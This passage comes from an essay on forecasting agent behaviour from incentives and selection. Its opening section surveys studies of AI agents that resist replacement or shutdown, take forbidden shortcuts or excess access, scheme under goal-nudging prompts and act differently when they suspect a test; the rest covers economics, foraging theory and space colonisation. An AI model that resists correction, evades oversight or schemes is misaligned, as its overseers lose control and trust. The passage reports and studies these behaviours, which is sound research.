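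Suppose the deployed system scores 80% and the candidate 81.5%. A model could reasonably decide that the improvement does or doesn't justify switching. But if it keeps the deployed system when playing that system and recommends the candidate when playing the candidate, its role has changed its decision. The researchers call how often this happens the self-preservation rate. Across 1,000 scenarios, the rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast, and most of the 23 models exceeded 40%.

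A model that tossed a coin each time would have a rate of 25%, but it would reverse in the opposite direction just as often. The tested models hardly ever did that, so chance can't explain the high rates. General caution about upgrades can't explain them either. When judging as outsiders, models mostly gave the same verdicts as in the candidate's role, and the models with the highest rates departed from their outsider verdicts mainly when playing the deployed system.

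The bias was strongest when the candidate was less than two percentage points better, which left more room for argument. When the deployed system was a known security risk and the candidate was just as capable but safer, an agent whose goal was to help the company should have accepted replacement, but six models still had rates between 31% and 78%.

More reasoning usually reduced the bias. The rate for gpt-oss-20b fell from 69.8% at its lowest reasoning setting to 37.9% at its highest. Bostrom expected more intelligent agents to be better at recognising useful means, so one might have predicted the opposite. The extra reasoning may have helped the model either to compare the scores fairly or to guess what the researchers were testing.

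Describing the candidate as a fine-tuned version of the deployed system also lowered the rate, by 8.7 points in one Qwen model and 16.5 in another. This would make sense if the models treated such a successor as a continuation of themselves. But a low rate needn't mean good judgement, because a model that always defers is consistent in both roles even if its decisions are bad. In a test with real products, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly any challenger, including some with lower scores.

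### Changes during training

Reinforcement learning trains a model directly to achieve results, so one might expect it to strengthen the model's pursuit of useful means. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested this by following one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. They used InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 written scenarios about behaviours such as avoiding shutdown, self-copying and hiding unwanted behaviour. The model wrote what it would do in each scenario, and another language model judged whether the answer showed the behaviour being tested.

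| Stage of training | Answers showing instrumental behaviour | How often two judges agreed |
|---|---|---|
| After training on worked examples | 25.0% | 75% |
| After training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.2% | 64% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 55% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 78% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 88% |

The reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers to problems a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that such training gives a model little reason to acquire resources or protect itself. A larger model from the same family also ended lower than it started, going from 35.5% to 22.4%, but the researchers didn't test it in between.

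The peak is less certain than the final decline. The judges agreed on 55% of answers at step 200, and two judges who each said yes to a random half would agree on 50% on average, so the peak rate depends heavily on the judge. The scenarios gave the model no tools, so the results describe what it wrote, not what it would have done. The researchers also cut off answers after 1,024 tokens. If the model learned to reason at greater length, some later answers may have ended before it stated a plan.

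A forecaster who tested the model at step 200 would have badly mispredicted the final version's behaviour. Only 6 of the 19 scenarios that produced instrumental answers at the start of the study still did so at the end, and 3 others had begun to.

### Unclear orders and honest mistakes

An agent that keeps working after an order to stop may be protecting itself, or it may doubt that the order is genuine. That doubt can be sensible, because attackers often hide false instructions in the files and web pages that an agent reads. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that later analysis traced much of the resistance in one well-known shutdown test to a different cause, ambiguous instructions.

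Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, gave agents a way to check whether a shutdown request came from their real operator. They inserted shutdown requests into records of programming work and ran 63,000 tests on seven models. Agents failed to comply in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of tests across three collections of tasks. In earlier runs without the check, the rates were usually much higher.

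| Model, on the same set of command-line tasks | Failed to comply, with a way to check | Failed to comply, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% |

The agents with a check also had clearer instructions about how to respond, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the check. But it suggests that most of Fable 5's apparent resistance came from uncertainty about the request. In another test, the researchers hid false shutdown requests in data that the agents were reading. Fable 5 stopped for one of 32, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26. A test that counted every failure to stop as resistance would give Fable 5 the worse score, even though it was harder to fool.

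Some agents still resisted after confirming that a request was genuine. Agents often said they wanted to finish or submit their work, and some treated a warning about running out of budget as a reason to hurry. They complied most readily when told that the task itself had been cancelled. This fits the prediction that resistance fades when it no longer helps with the task, although the messages also differed in other ways.

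Mistakes can also look like attempts to gain power. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) had seven models look after a Linux computer and checked whether they took more access or resources than their tasks required. After corrections based on human review, the rates ranged from 0 to about 5.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, partly because it could see a list of future tasks and started on them without being asked, guessing from their names what to do. Threatening to terminate models that performed poorly didn't raise the overall rate, which before the corrections was 2% without the threat and 1% with it.

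In the same study, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60–70% of genuine security alerts telling it to abandon its task, usually because it misclassified them as attempts at manipulation. Azarm and colleagues recorded these rejections separately from power-seeking, for which the model scored about 1%. Another team might have counted them as resistance to oversight and reported a far higher figure.

### Roles, tests and stories

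A model may also resist shutdown simply because it is playing a role, for example if an experimenter's prompt tells it that it is a determined agent with a secret aim. In *Understanding when and why agents scheme*, Hopman, Elstner and colleagues varied both the agent and its circumstances in four realistic settings. According to Elstner's summary, agents almost never schemed under ordinary conditions. The one exception was Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which schemed 3% of the time in one setting. Prompts designed to encourage independence and the pursuit of goals could produce high rates of scheming.

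*Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in Google's own research code. Gemini models didn't scheme without prompting, but sometimes did when a prompt encouraged them to act independently or gave them a hidden goal. *AutoHoney* tested models deliberately given conflicting goals. The presence of a goal and the severity of a threat helped predict scheming, while urgency had little effect.

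These results may be less reassuring than they look, because users do give agents goals. But the results don't show that a model keeps a user's goal when the prompt changes.

Awareness of being tested could bias the results in either direction. A model might behave well because it suspects it is being watched, or it might treat a dramatic threat as part of a game. When Migliarini and colleagues told a reasoning model that it was taking part in an evaluation, its self-preservation rate fell from 33.2% to 19.7%, but the rate for a similar model without extended reasoning hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues could read the private reasoning of three models. Two of them, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B, called the situation a probable test in at least 95% of episodes, yet still showed self-preservation in 29% and 48%. Suspecting a test therefore doesn't remove the behaviour, but these results don't show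 how the models would act if they thought the situation was real.

Stories are harder to rule out as a cause, because they affect a model long before anyone tests it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added text about well-behaved AI to a model's initial training, and misbehaviour fell from 45% to 9%, while text about misbehaving AI increased it. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. The theory of convergent means does not cover what an agent has read, so such large effects suggest that at least some of this behaviour has another source, as the account of assistants as characters would predict.

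Imitation might also explain why models protect one another. Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research in which models acted to preserve other models, possibly because human writing often describes people protecting those they care about. An agent could also have an instrumental reason to keep another model running if that model is useful to it. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter would need to vary whether the other model's survival helped with the task.

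### Why the rates cannot be pooled

It is tempting to average these figures into a single estimate of how often AI agents protect themselves. But the studies counted different things.

| Study | What counted as a case | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | Using a shortcut, including a permitted one | 0–17% of runs |
| Zhang and colleagues | Preventing, delaying or protesting against a change to the agent | 4–64% of episodes |
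| Migliarini and colleagues | Reversing a recommendation when the role changes | 3.5–78% of paired decisions |
| Biyani and colleagues | Failing to stop when the agent could check the request | 0–12% of tests in any one collection |
| Azarm and colleagues | Taking more access or resources than the task required | 0–5.6% of tasks |

Three of these studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model showed self-preservation in 64% of Zhang and colleagues' episodes, used shortcuts in 16.7% of the office runs and failed to comply with at most 1.1% of the shutdown requests it could check. The average of these rates, about 27%, would be a poor forecast for any of the three studies.

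Zhang and colleagues deliberately started with all eight pressures in place as a stress test, so the scenarios weren't a random sample of agents' work either. Their 26.4% figure describes that test and would change with a different mix of scenarios. They also counted delays, including cases in which Claude Haiku 5.5 handed a decision back to the person who had delegated it, which some people would call caution.

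Comparisons within one study are more reliable because the definition of a case stays the same. The drop from 17 runs to one when a permitted shortcut became useless is more informative about the theory than any overall rate.

### Forecasting from incentives alone

A forecaster who followed the simplest version of the theory and put a 90% chance on the agent using the shortcut in each of the 1,680 office runs would have scored about 2.2 bits per run worse than even odds. Forecasting the actual rate, 5.1%, would have scored 0.71 bits per run better than even odds. Most of that gain comes from knowing that these agents usually keep to the official procedure, which a forecaster couldn't work out from the incentives.

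Knowing which of the eight conditions applied would have added only about 0.04 bits of information per run, and so would knowing whether the run used one of the two Gemini models. Both gains are small because shortcuts were rare. Incentives were more useful for predicting where shortcuts would occur, since agents were nine times as likely to take a forbidden shortcut when the official procedure was blocked. This could help an engineer decide which situations to monitor.

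Where self-preservation is common, differences between models can matter much more than differences in incentives. In Zhang and colleagues' controlled scenarios, the rate of self-preservation fell from about 30% to 21% when agents faced a restriction instead of deletion. If both versions were equally common, knowing which one an agent faced would give a forecaster only about 0.01 bits of information about whether it would show self-preservation. Knowing whether the agent was Gemini 3.1 Pro or Gemini 4 Argon, if both were equally likely, would give about 0.33 bits, although these two models had the highest and lowest rates.

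Models also responded differently to the same change in incentives. When Claude Haiku 5.5 faced a restriction instead of deletion, its outcome-blocking self-preservation fell by 39 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which protected itself most often, hardly changed when the researchers relaxed any of the eight pressures, so its incentives did little to explain its behaviour.

The theory allows for such differences, since some models may be better at finding useful means and others may care more about following rules, as Thorstad cares about not robbing banks. But a forecaster has to find out which explanation applies to a given model, and can't tell from its capability alone. Migliarini and colleagues found high and low rates among both strong and weak models, and in Zhang and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 5.5 protected itself far less often than the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5.

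A model's past behaviour is a better guide. The 15 models ranked in a similar order on Zhang and colleagues' controlled scenarios and on their other scenarios (correlation 0.74), so a forecaster who had seen how a model behaved in one group could make a fair guess about the other. But a model's record may not carry over to the developer's next model. A forecaster who expected Gemini 4 Argon to behave like Gemini 3.1 Pro would have given self-preservation a 64% chance in episodes where the true rate was 4%, and would have scored about 0.4 bits per episode worse than someone who always guessed 50%.

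## What budgets and competition predict in markets

In the experiments on AI agents, knowing which model was acting often helped a forecaster more than knowing its incentives. Economists can often predict behaviour without knowing about the individual actor, because they mostly predict crowds. They expect drivers as a group to buy less petrol when the price rises, without knowing where any of them is going. The textbook explanation is that each driver weighs the value of a trip against its cost. In 1962 the economist Gary Becker showed that demand would fall even if people made no such comparison.

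### Shoppers who choose at random

Suppose a shopper has 12 coins to spend on tea, at 2 coins a packet, and sugar, at 1 coin a bag. The shopper could buy 6 packets of tea, 12 bags of sugar, or any mixture that costs 12 coins. Becker imagined shoppers who choose among these options at random, with each equally likely. They buy 3 packets of tea on average. If the price of tea rises to 3 coins, 12 coins will buy at most 4 packets, so the average falls to 2.

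When shoppers' choices are spread evenly along the budget line, average demand is income / (2 × price), as Peck (2006) shows. A shopper who deliberately spent half their income on tea would buy the same amounts. If the choices are spread unevenly, but shoppers spend an average share *a* of their income on tea and that average stays the same when the price changes, average demand is *a* × income / price.

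The higher price of tea makes shoppers poorer, but that is only part of the reason they buy less. At the old prices, the average basket was 3 packets of tea and 6 bags of sugar, which costs 15 coins at the new prices. If everyone received 3 extra coins, so that they could still afford that basket, they would still buy only 2.5 packets on average. Students can reproduce both results in a spreadsheet, as Peck (2018) suggests, and see that some shoppers buy more tea after the price rises even though total purchases fall.

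A falling demand curve is therefore poor evidence that people are maximising anything. Some economists defend rational choice theory by saying that people behave "as if" they were maximising, whatever goes on in their heads. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* uses Becker's model to argue that this defence is weak.

### Kirzner's reply

Becker's calculation starts from a price that somebody else has set, and the economist Israel Kirzner objected to this in the same year. *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction* (Langlois, 2009) summarises his objection that Becker had not eliminated rationality, because he still assumed shoppers who take prices as given. Kirzner argued that not everyone in a market can take prices as given. According to Econlib, it follows that at least some people must be acting purposefully.

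Suppose a shop receives 200 packets of tea a week and has 100 shoppers who choose at random. At 2 coins a packet they try to buy about 300 packets, and at 3 coins about 200. The price will rise from 2 to 3 only if someone raises it, perhaps a shopkeeper who notices the empty shelves.

Kirzner's objection doesn't affect Becker's forecast of how shoppers will respond to a price change. It matters more for Becker's broader remark that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational". Sundstrom (2014) warns against overinterpreting this remark. Shoppers who choose at random buy less of a good when its price rises, but that doesn't mean the market allocates goods efficiently.

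### Traders who bid at random

Three decades later, Gode and Sunder let traders set prices at random too, in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993). They used a double auction, in which buyers can bid and sellers can name asking prices at any time, and a trade happens when a bid meets or exceeds an asking price. Each buyer had a private value for each unit, and each seller had a private cost. A buyer who valued a unit at 100 and paid 80 made a profit of 20.

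Gode and Sunder compared human traders with two kinds of program. One chose any price up to 200 at random. The other also chose at random but could not trade at a loss, so it never bid above its value or asked below its cost. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, recalls that this strategy took one line of code and did so well that he and Gode spent months looking for bugs. Duffy (2006), in *Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments*, gives the average efficiencies, where efficiency is the traders' total profit as a share of the largest possible total.

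| Traders | Average efficiency |
|---|---|
| Random, losses allowed | 78.3% |
| Random, losses forbidden | 98.7% |
| People | 97.6% |

The ban on losses alone can't explain the 98.7% efficiency. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* (Tubaro, 2009) gives an example in which five buyers value a unit at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and five sellers have costs of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The best arrangement pairs 10 with 1, 8 with 3 and 6 with 5, for a total profit of 15. If the traders instead pair 10 with 9, 8 with 7 and so on, nobody makes a loss, but the total profit is 5, an efficiency of 33%.

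The auction's rules make such poor pairings less likely. A buyer with a high value tends to bid more, even when bidding at random, and the highest bid takes priority. Suppose a seller with no costs auctions one item. One buyer values it at 1, and a large crowd of others each value it at *v*, which is less than 1. Everyone bids at random up to their value. In a large crowd someone will bid almost *v*, so the keenest buyer wins with probability 1 − *v*. Expected efficiency is therefore

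(1 − *v*) × 1 + *v* × *v* = 1 − *v* + *v*²,

which is never below 75%. If the crowd's value is low, it rarely wins, and if it is high, little is lost when it does. If the seller gave the item to someone at random, efficiency would be close to *v*, which could be almost zero. Sunder reports that letting sellers name prices as well raises the minimum from 75% to 81%.

### What the random traders had to know

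Gode and Sunder described the ban on losses as a budget constraint that the market imposes. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, reply that no real market could impose it. If a buyer has 200 coins and values a coat at 50, the market can stop a bid of 250, but only the buyer knows that a bid of 120 would be a mistake. Tubaro agrees that the ban is a weak form of rationality.

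This objection seems right, and it changes what a forecaster has to assume. The traders need to know what each unit is worth to them and refuse to trade at a loss, but they don't need to plan, remember or learn. They also had to trade their most valuable units first, a rule that Duffy thinks was quite important to the results.

Gode and Sunder also reported that the random traders' prices approached the equilibrium price, at which buyers want exactly as much as sellers offer. The units that offer the largest gains tend to trade early, which narrows the range of possible prices for later trades, but the range is wide again when a new trading period begins. Gjerstad and Shachat found a median standard deviation of 8.53 for the random traders' prices and 1.70 for people's. Programs that learned from earlier bids and offers came close to people, at 1.74. Random trading therefore predicts efficiency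 much better than the price of the next trade.

Budgets and competition don't always predict the average price. Cliff and Bruten (1997) showed in *Zero is Not Enough* that random traders can miss the equilibrium price by a wide and predictable margin when supply and demand are asymmetric. Of the four market shapes they compared, only the one used by Gode and Sunder, in which supply and demand roughly mirror each other, produced the equilibrium price.

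For example, suppose many sellers each have a cost of 50, and a few buyers each value a unit at 150. Competition among the sellers should push the price down to about 50. But random sellers never ask for less than 50 and often ask for more, so the average price is higher. If each trade came from a single random bid and a single random offer, the average price would be about 100. Cliff (2008) explains in *Market-Based Systems* that in a symmetric market, prices that are too high cancel out those that are too low. Cliff and Bruten's improved traders adjusted their profit margins after seeing other bids and trades, and came significantly closer to human behaviour.

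Models of random traders sometimes predict better than the standard theory. The theory predicts that a price ceiling set above the equilibrium price will have no effect, but in experiments with people, prices fell. They also fall among random traders, because the ceiling removes the highest asking prices. Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, also describes a model of random orders on the London Stock Exchange that explained 96% of the variance in the spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices. The researchers estimated the model's main parameters from the exchange's own data, so it relied on a record of past trading.

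### Survival without intention

Rules and budgets limit what traders can do at any moment, and competition affects which traders remain later. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that firms survive by making a profit, whatever their goals. They need only a positive profit, not the largest possible one, and doing better than their actual rivals is enough to earn it.

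Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be travelling later. If there are ten roads, this knowledge gives the economist 3.3 bits of information about the road of any traveller who is still moving, but none about which road a particular traveller will choose at the start. If the petrol stations move to another road, the pattern of travel will change even though no traveller has changed course. Similarly, Alchian's forecasts are about the characteristics of a market's firms as a group and need not be true of any particular firm.

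Survival is also weak evidence of skill. In another of Alchian's examples, borrowed from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Someone who met only the players still ahead might mistake their luck for skill.

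The economist Sidney Winter accepted that competition removes some firms but doubted that the survivors would behave as if they maximised profit. Selection can spread a way of doing business only if firms keep using it, the profitable ones expand, and conditions stay the same for long enough. If a firm makes money through a single lucky decision, or its owner spends the profits instead of reinvesting them, its methods may not become more common.

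Winter's doubts are most serious for predictions about new conditions. Suppose one bakery always charges 3 coins for a loaf, while another calculates the most profitable price, which also happens to be 3. Competition favours neither bakery while their prices are the same. If the cost of flour doubles, the second bakery will raise its price and the first won't. A forecaster who assumed that every surviving bakery was maximising profit would be right about both before the change but wrong about the first one afterwards, when the forecast matters.

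### When markets reward accurate beliefs

Many economic models assume that investors have correct beliefs, as Blume and Easley (2007) observe in *Market Competition and Selection*. Competition might justify this assumption if investors with false beliefs lost their money to better-informed ones.

Suppose two traders, Ann and Ben, bet on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Ann knows this, but Ben thinks the coin is fair. Each starts with 100 coins and bets all their money every round, split between heads and tails in proportion to the probabilities they believe. The winning bets share the whole pool in proportion to their size. If the first toss is heads, Ann's 60 coins and Ben's 50 share 200, so Ann receives about 109 and Ben about 91.

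As with the gambler and the bookmaker, the difference between their forecasting scores, here 0.029 bits a toss, determines how fast Ann pulls ahead. After 100 tosses she will typically be about seven times as rich as Ben, and the pool's odds for heads will have moved from 55% to close to 59%. Selection is slow, though, and Ben will still have about an 18% chance of being ahead.

Patience can outweigh accuracy. If Ann spends 5% of her wealth each round and Ben spends 2%, Ben's extra saving gives him an advantage of 0.045 bits a round, which is more than Ann gains from her better beliefs. In the long run Ben will own almost everything, and the odds will settle near 50%. Blume and Easley proved more generally that if traders can bet on every event that matters, and the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits, only patience and the accuracy of their beliefs determine which traders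 last. Among equally patient traders, those with the most accurate beliefs last.

The result assumes that traders are too averse to ruin to bet all their money. A trader who knows the true odds and cares only about expected winnings would put everything on heads whenever the pool made that bet favourable. This trader has correct beliefs and maximises expected utility, but goes broke at the first tails and has less than a 1% chance of surviving ten tosses.

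The result can also fail if traders have no way to bet on some important events. For example, someone who overestimates the return on their savings may save more than a realist and end up richer. To predict whether the market will favour accurate traders, a forecaster therefore needs to know what traders can bet on and how much they save, as well as what they believe.

### How little individual consistency implies about total demand

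A market of consistent shoppers is not necessarily more orderly than a market of random ones. Suppose a fisher owns 12 fish, a baker owns 12 loaves, and loaves cost 1 coin each. The fisher likes to eat one loaf with every fish, while the baker likes two loaves with each. Both sell what they own and buy as many of their preferred meals as they can afford.

| Price of a fish | Fisher wants | Baker wants | Total |
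|---|---|---|---|
| 1 coin | 6 fish | 4 fish | 10 fish |
| 2 coins | 8 fish | 3 fish | 11 fish |

Total demand for fish rises with the price because a higher price makes the fisher richer. Both people choose consistently, so each would pass the tests economists use to check individual choices. If they spent their money at random, as Becker's shoppers do, they would want 12 fish on average at the lower price and 9 at the higher one.

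In the early 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved a theorem about excess demand, which is the amount of each good that people want minus the amount they already own, at every set of prices. Total excess demand has to meet a few conditions. It changes without jumps as prices change. It depends only on relative prices, so doubling every price leaves it the same. And the value of what people plan to buy equals the value of what they plan to sell.

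The Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem states that any pattern meeting these conditions is the total excess demand of some group of consistent consumers, as long as there are at least as many consumers as goods and no price is too close to zero. Total demand for a good can therefore rise and fall repeatedly as its price increases, and several prices can balance supply and demand. A forecaster who knows only that every consumer is consistent can do no better than chance at predicting whether total demand will rise or fall when a price goes up.

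Like the orthogonality thesis, this theorem is about what is possible. Its proof can use whatever tastes and possessions produce the required pattern, and real populations may never have them. Assuming that people choose consistently also predicts more when an economist can observe how income varies from person to person. Tubaro notes that the theorem and the experiments with random traders together suggest that individual rationality is neither necessary nor sufficient for orderly markets. Assuming that people choose at random can give a sharper forecast than assuming consistency, because it specifies how often they make each choice, while consistency leaves their tastes completely open.

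### Predicting a crowd and predicting one trader

Becker's shoppers are also much easier to predict as a group than individually. When the price of tea rises from 2 coins to 3, each shopper picks a new basket at random, and one in three buys more tea than before. These random differences between shoppers average out as the group grows.

| Number of shoppers | Chance that they buy less tea in total | Gain over even odds (bits) |
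|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0.08 |
| 10 | 94% | 0.65 |
| 100 | More than 99.999% | Almost 1 |

A forecaster can learn something about a single shopper from their budget. A shopper with 12 coins can buy at most 4 packets at the higher price. This rules out a third of the amounts that were possible before, which gives the forecaster about 0.58 bits of information. But the forecaster still can't tell which of the remaining amounts the shopper will choose.

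Intelligence can also matter a lot to one trader while making little difference to the market's efficiency. Cliff reports that in laboratory markets at IBM in 2001, two kinds of trading program averaged efficiencies of 1.03 and 1.02, while the people trading with them averaged 0.88. Someone predicting who would make the most money needed to know which traders were programs, even though markets of Gode and Sunder's random traders had been about as efficient as markets of people.

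Forecasts about crowds also depend on the members choosing separately. If all 100 shoppers copied one leader, the group would buy more tea whenever the leader did, and a forecast about the total would be no better than a forecast about one person. Many copies of a trading program reacting to the same data could cause the same problem. Even partial copying can change a market's behaviour. Duffy describes simulated traders whose otherwise random prices leaned towards the previous period's average. Their markets produced bubbles and crashes comparable to those in experiments with people.

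## What natural selection predicts about animals, extraterrestrials and AI

Biologists can't ask a small bird what it wants, so they know even less about their subjects' goals than economists do. They can still predict roughly how long the bird will search one tree before flying to the next. The prediction works because birds that searched badly left fewer descendants, much as firms that lost money disappeared from the market in Alchian's account.

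### Variation, inheritance and success

Natural selection happens wherever individuals differ, offspring resemble their parents, and some of the inherited differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves. None of these conditions requires a particular chemistry or requires the individuals to want anything.

Suppose that in a large population, one bird in a thousand has an inherited habit that lets it leave 2% more offspring than other birds. The odds that a given bird has the habit grow by 2% each generation. After 500 generations, the odds have grown about 20,000-fold, and 95% of the birds have the habit. Someone who knows only which habit works better can then guess what a randomly chosen bird does, and gains about 0.7 of a possible 1 bit of information. If offspring didn't resemble their parents, the habit would stay rare however useful it was.

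Animals need not understand why their behaviour helps them survive. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the systems theorist Francis Heylighen describes how selection equips animals with what the psychologist Donald Campbell called "vicarious selectors". These are senses and feelings that make an animal reject a bad option before that option can kill it. An animal spits out a bitter berry because it tastes bad, without knowing anything about poison. These selectors can fail, since some poisonous fruits taste sweet. A forecast based on selection is therefore most reliable when an animal's surroundings resemble those of its ancestors.

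### When to leave a patch of food

A bird searching a bush finds food quickly at first, then more slowly as it uses up the food. Eventually it would do better to leave, but flying to the next bush takes time. In 1976 the ecologist Eric Charnov published the marginal value theorem, which gives the best time to leave. A forager that maximises its long-run rate of food intake should leave a patch, such as a bush, when its rate there falls to its overall average, including travel time.

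Suppose a bird that has spent *t* minutes in a patch has found a share *t*/(*t* + 4) of the food there, and that the journey between patches takes *T* minutes. Its average intake per minute is

*t* / [(*t* + 4)(*t* + *T*)].

Setting the derivative to zero gives *t*² = 4*T*, so the best stay is √(4*T*). If the journey takes 9 minutes, the bird should stay for 6. By then it will have found 60% of the patch's food and will be finding another 4% per minute, which is also its average over the 15-minute cycle. If the journey takes 16 minutes, it should stay for 8.

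In 1977 the zoologist Richard Cowie tested the theorem on great tits in an indoor aviary. The birds searched for pieces of mealworm in pots of sawdust on artificial trees. Cowie simulated longer journeys by fitting the pots with lids that were harder to remove. The birds stayed longer when the lids took longer to open, and their stays were close to the predicted lengths, especially once Cowie allowed for the energy they spent travelling and searching.

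Later tests fit the theorem less well. In 2001 the biologist Peter Nonacs surveyed 26 studies and found that foragers fairly consistently stayed in a food patch longer than the theorem predicted. If the theorem were merely imprecise, some animals would have left too early. Nonacs used simulations to show that animals should stay longer when other influences on survival and breeding are included, such as how well fed they are and the risk of predation. For example, a well-fed bird has little reason to cross open ground for a slightly faster meal.

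Overstaying also slows feeding very little, so selection may do little to correct it. In the example with the 9-minute journey, a bird that stays for 9 minutes instead of 6 gets its food only 4% more slowly.

A forecaster who knew about this tendency might expect a stay of 6 to 9 minutes. If every whole number of minutes from 1 to 16 had seemed equally likely before, narrowing the range to these four gains 2 of the 4 bits needed to predict the exact number. The forecaster can do this without knowing what the bird wants, but must know how far apart the patches are, how quickly they run out and what else affects a bird's chances of leaving offspring.

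### What an alien body would have to be like

Most predictions about extraterrestrial life extrapolate from Earth. For example, eye-like organs have evolved here at least 40 times, so they may well have evolved elsewhere. But Earth is only one case, and no theory rules out an alien without eyes. Some evolutionary biologists have therefore tried to make predictions from natural selection alone.

Natural selection is the only known process that produces the appearance of design without a designer. A molecule that only copied itself might never improve, for example because it never made a mistake. But anything with senses, movement or a metabolism must have accumulated many small improvements through selection, unless an evolved being designed it.

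Selection favours parts that copy themselves, but a complex organism needs parts that give up their own reproduction for the good of the whole. A liver cell can do this because it carries the same genes as the sperm or egg cells it supports. A worker termite shares half its genes, on average, with a full sibling, the same proportion it would share with its own offspring, so it loses nothing by helping its mother breed instead, provided this produces at least as many young. If the mother had many mates, most of the siblings would be half-siblings, who share only a quarter of the worker's genes, and the worker would have to help raise two of them to make up for each offspring it gave up.

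Unrelated partners can also combine if neither can reproduce alone, as did the two kinds of microbe whose descendants make up our cells. On this reasoning, a complex alien should consist of units within units, with something at each level that once ended conflict between the units. Often that would be a bottleneck, such as each new generation growing from a single cell.

This prediction is surprisingly definite for a creature nobody has seen, but it applies only if life becomes complex, which selection doesn't guarantee. The known examples of such mergers also all come from Earth. Like Minsky's argument about alien thinking, the prediction covers how aliens would be organised, but doesn't cover whether they would build radio telescopes or conquer their neighbours.

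### Competition at the edge of a colonised region

The economist Robin Hanson also tries to predict behaviour in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). He imagines colonists who send out "seeds", which could be anything from tiny probes to large ships. A seed that reaches an "oasis", such as a star, grows into a colony and uses the local resources to launch more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so each belongs to whoever gets there first.

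Suppose each trip between colonies covers 10 light-years and takes 100 years. Some lineages wait 100 years at each colony before they send out new colonists, so they advance 10 light-years every 200 years. Others wait 300 years and advance half as fast. After 100,000 years, the hasty lineages are 5,000 light-years from home and the patient ones 2,500. Everyone at the outer edge comes from a hasty lineage, even if almost all the founders were patient.

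Hanson's model lets colonists choose how long to wait, how far to send their seeds and how fast. If a colony launches *N* seeds and one in *A* survives the journey, it has *N*/*A* successful offspring on average. With *x* for the distance between generations and *T* for the time between them, the winning strategy at the edge has the largest possible

*x*/*T*, subject to *N*/*A* ≥ 1.

At the edge, *N*/*A* will equal exactly 1. If each colony there had two surviving offspring, some could launch a little sooner with fewer seeds, still replace themselves and pull ahead. So only one of a colony's seeds should survive on average, however many it sends, as with most wild plants.

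The model also implies that colonists will devote enormous resources to making seeds sturdier. Suppose one ordinary seed in a trillion survives, and the danger is the same over every light-year. If a sturdier seed faces half that danger, its chance of survival is the square root of one in a trillion, which is one in a million, so it is worth a million ordinary seeds.

*The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) assumes that colonists' tendencies vary and persist from parent to child, that there are enough generations for selection to sort them, and that nobody can coordinate the whole wave of colonization. The founders don't have to want the behaviour that selection produces. A strong government could prevent this selection by holding every colonist to one slow plan. Even without such a government, a home region that was still growing and innovating quickly could overtake and punish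 colonists who deviated. Hanson gave at least a 5% chance that these assumptions would together apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years.

The number of generations is uncertain because colonists might travel much further in each hop. *Space races* considers this case. Crossing 50,000 light-years takes 5,000 generations in hops of 10 light-years, but only five in hops of 10,000. Competition would then have far fewer chances to eliminate the founders' original preferences.

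Selection is also weaker behind the edge. A colony that gives up the race can stay where it is, because invading it would take more resources than the invader would gain. Hanson expects the habits of such stragglers to be fairly arbitrary, although they would eventually occupy most of the colonised volume. The descendants of even a few stragglers would soon fill the region, but if almost nobody stayed behind, it would be a wasteland of abandoned colonies. In 1998 Hanson had suggested that such a wasteland could explain why we see a lone inhabited planet amid vast unused resources. The model is therefore much more informative about the thin shell of fast-moving colonists than about the space behind it, where astronomers would have more to observe.

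### Searches for waste heat

Nearly all the energy a civilisation uses ends up as heat, whatever it uses the energy for. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed searching for the infrared glow of machinery that surrounds a star to collect its light. Astronomers call such machinery a Dyson sphere, even if it is a loose swarm of satellites. A civilisation that spread through its galaxy could build Dyson spheres around many stars and change the colour of the whole galaxy.

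Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014) note in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. I* that an infrared search needs few assumptions about alien technology. It relies on the conservation of energy, the laws of thermodynamics and the impossibility of travelling much faster than light. But whether it finds anything also depends on how civilisations behave. Wright and colleagues expect some to use vast amounts of energy, because life tends to grow exponentially until something stops it, and intelligence helps it get past obstacles.

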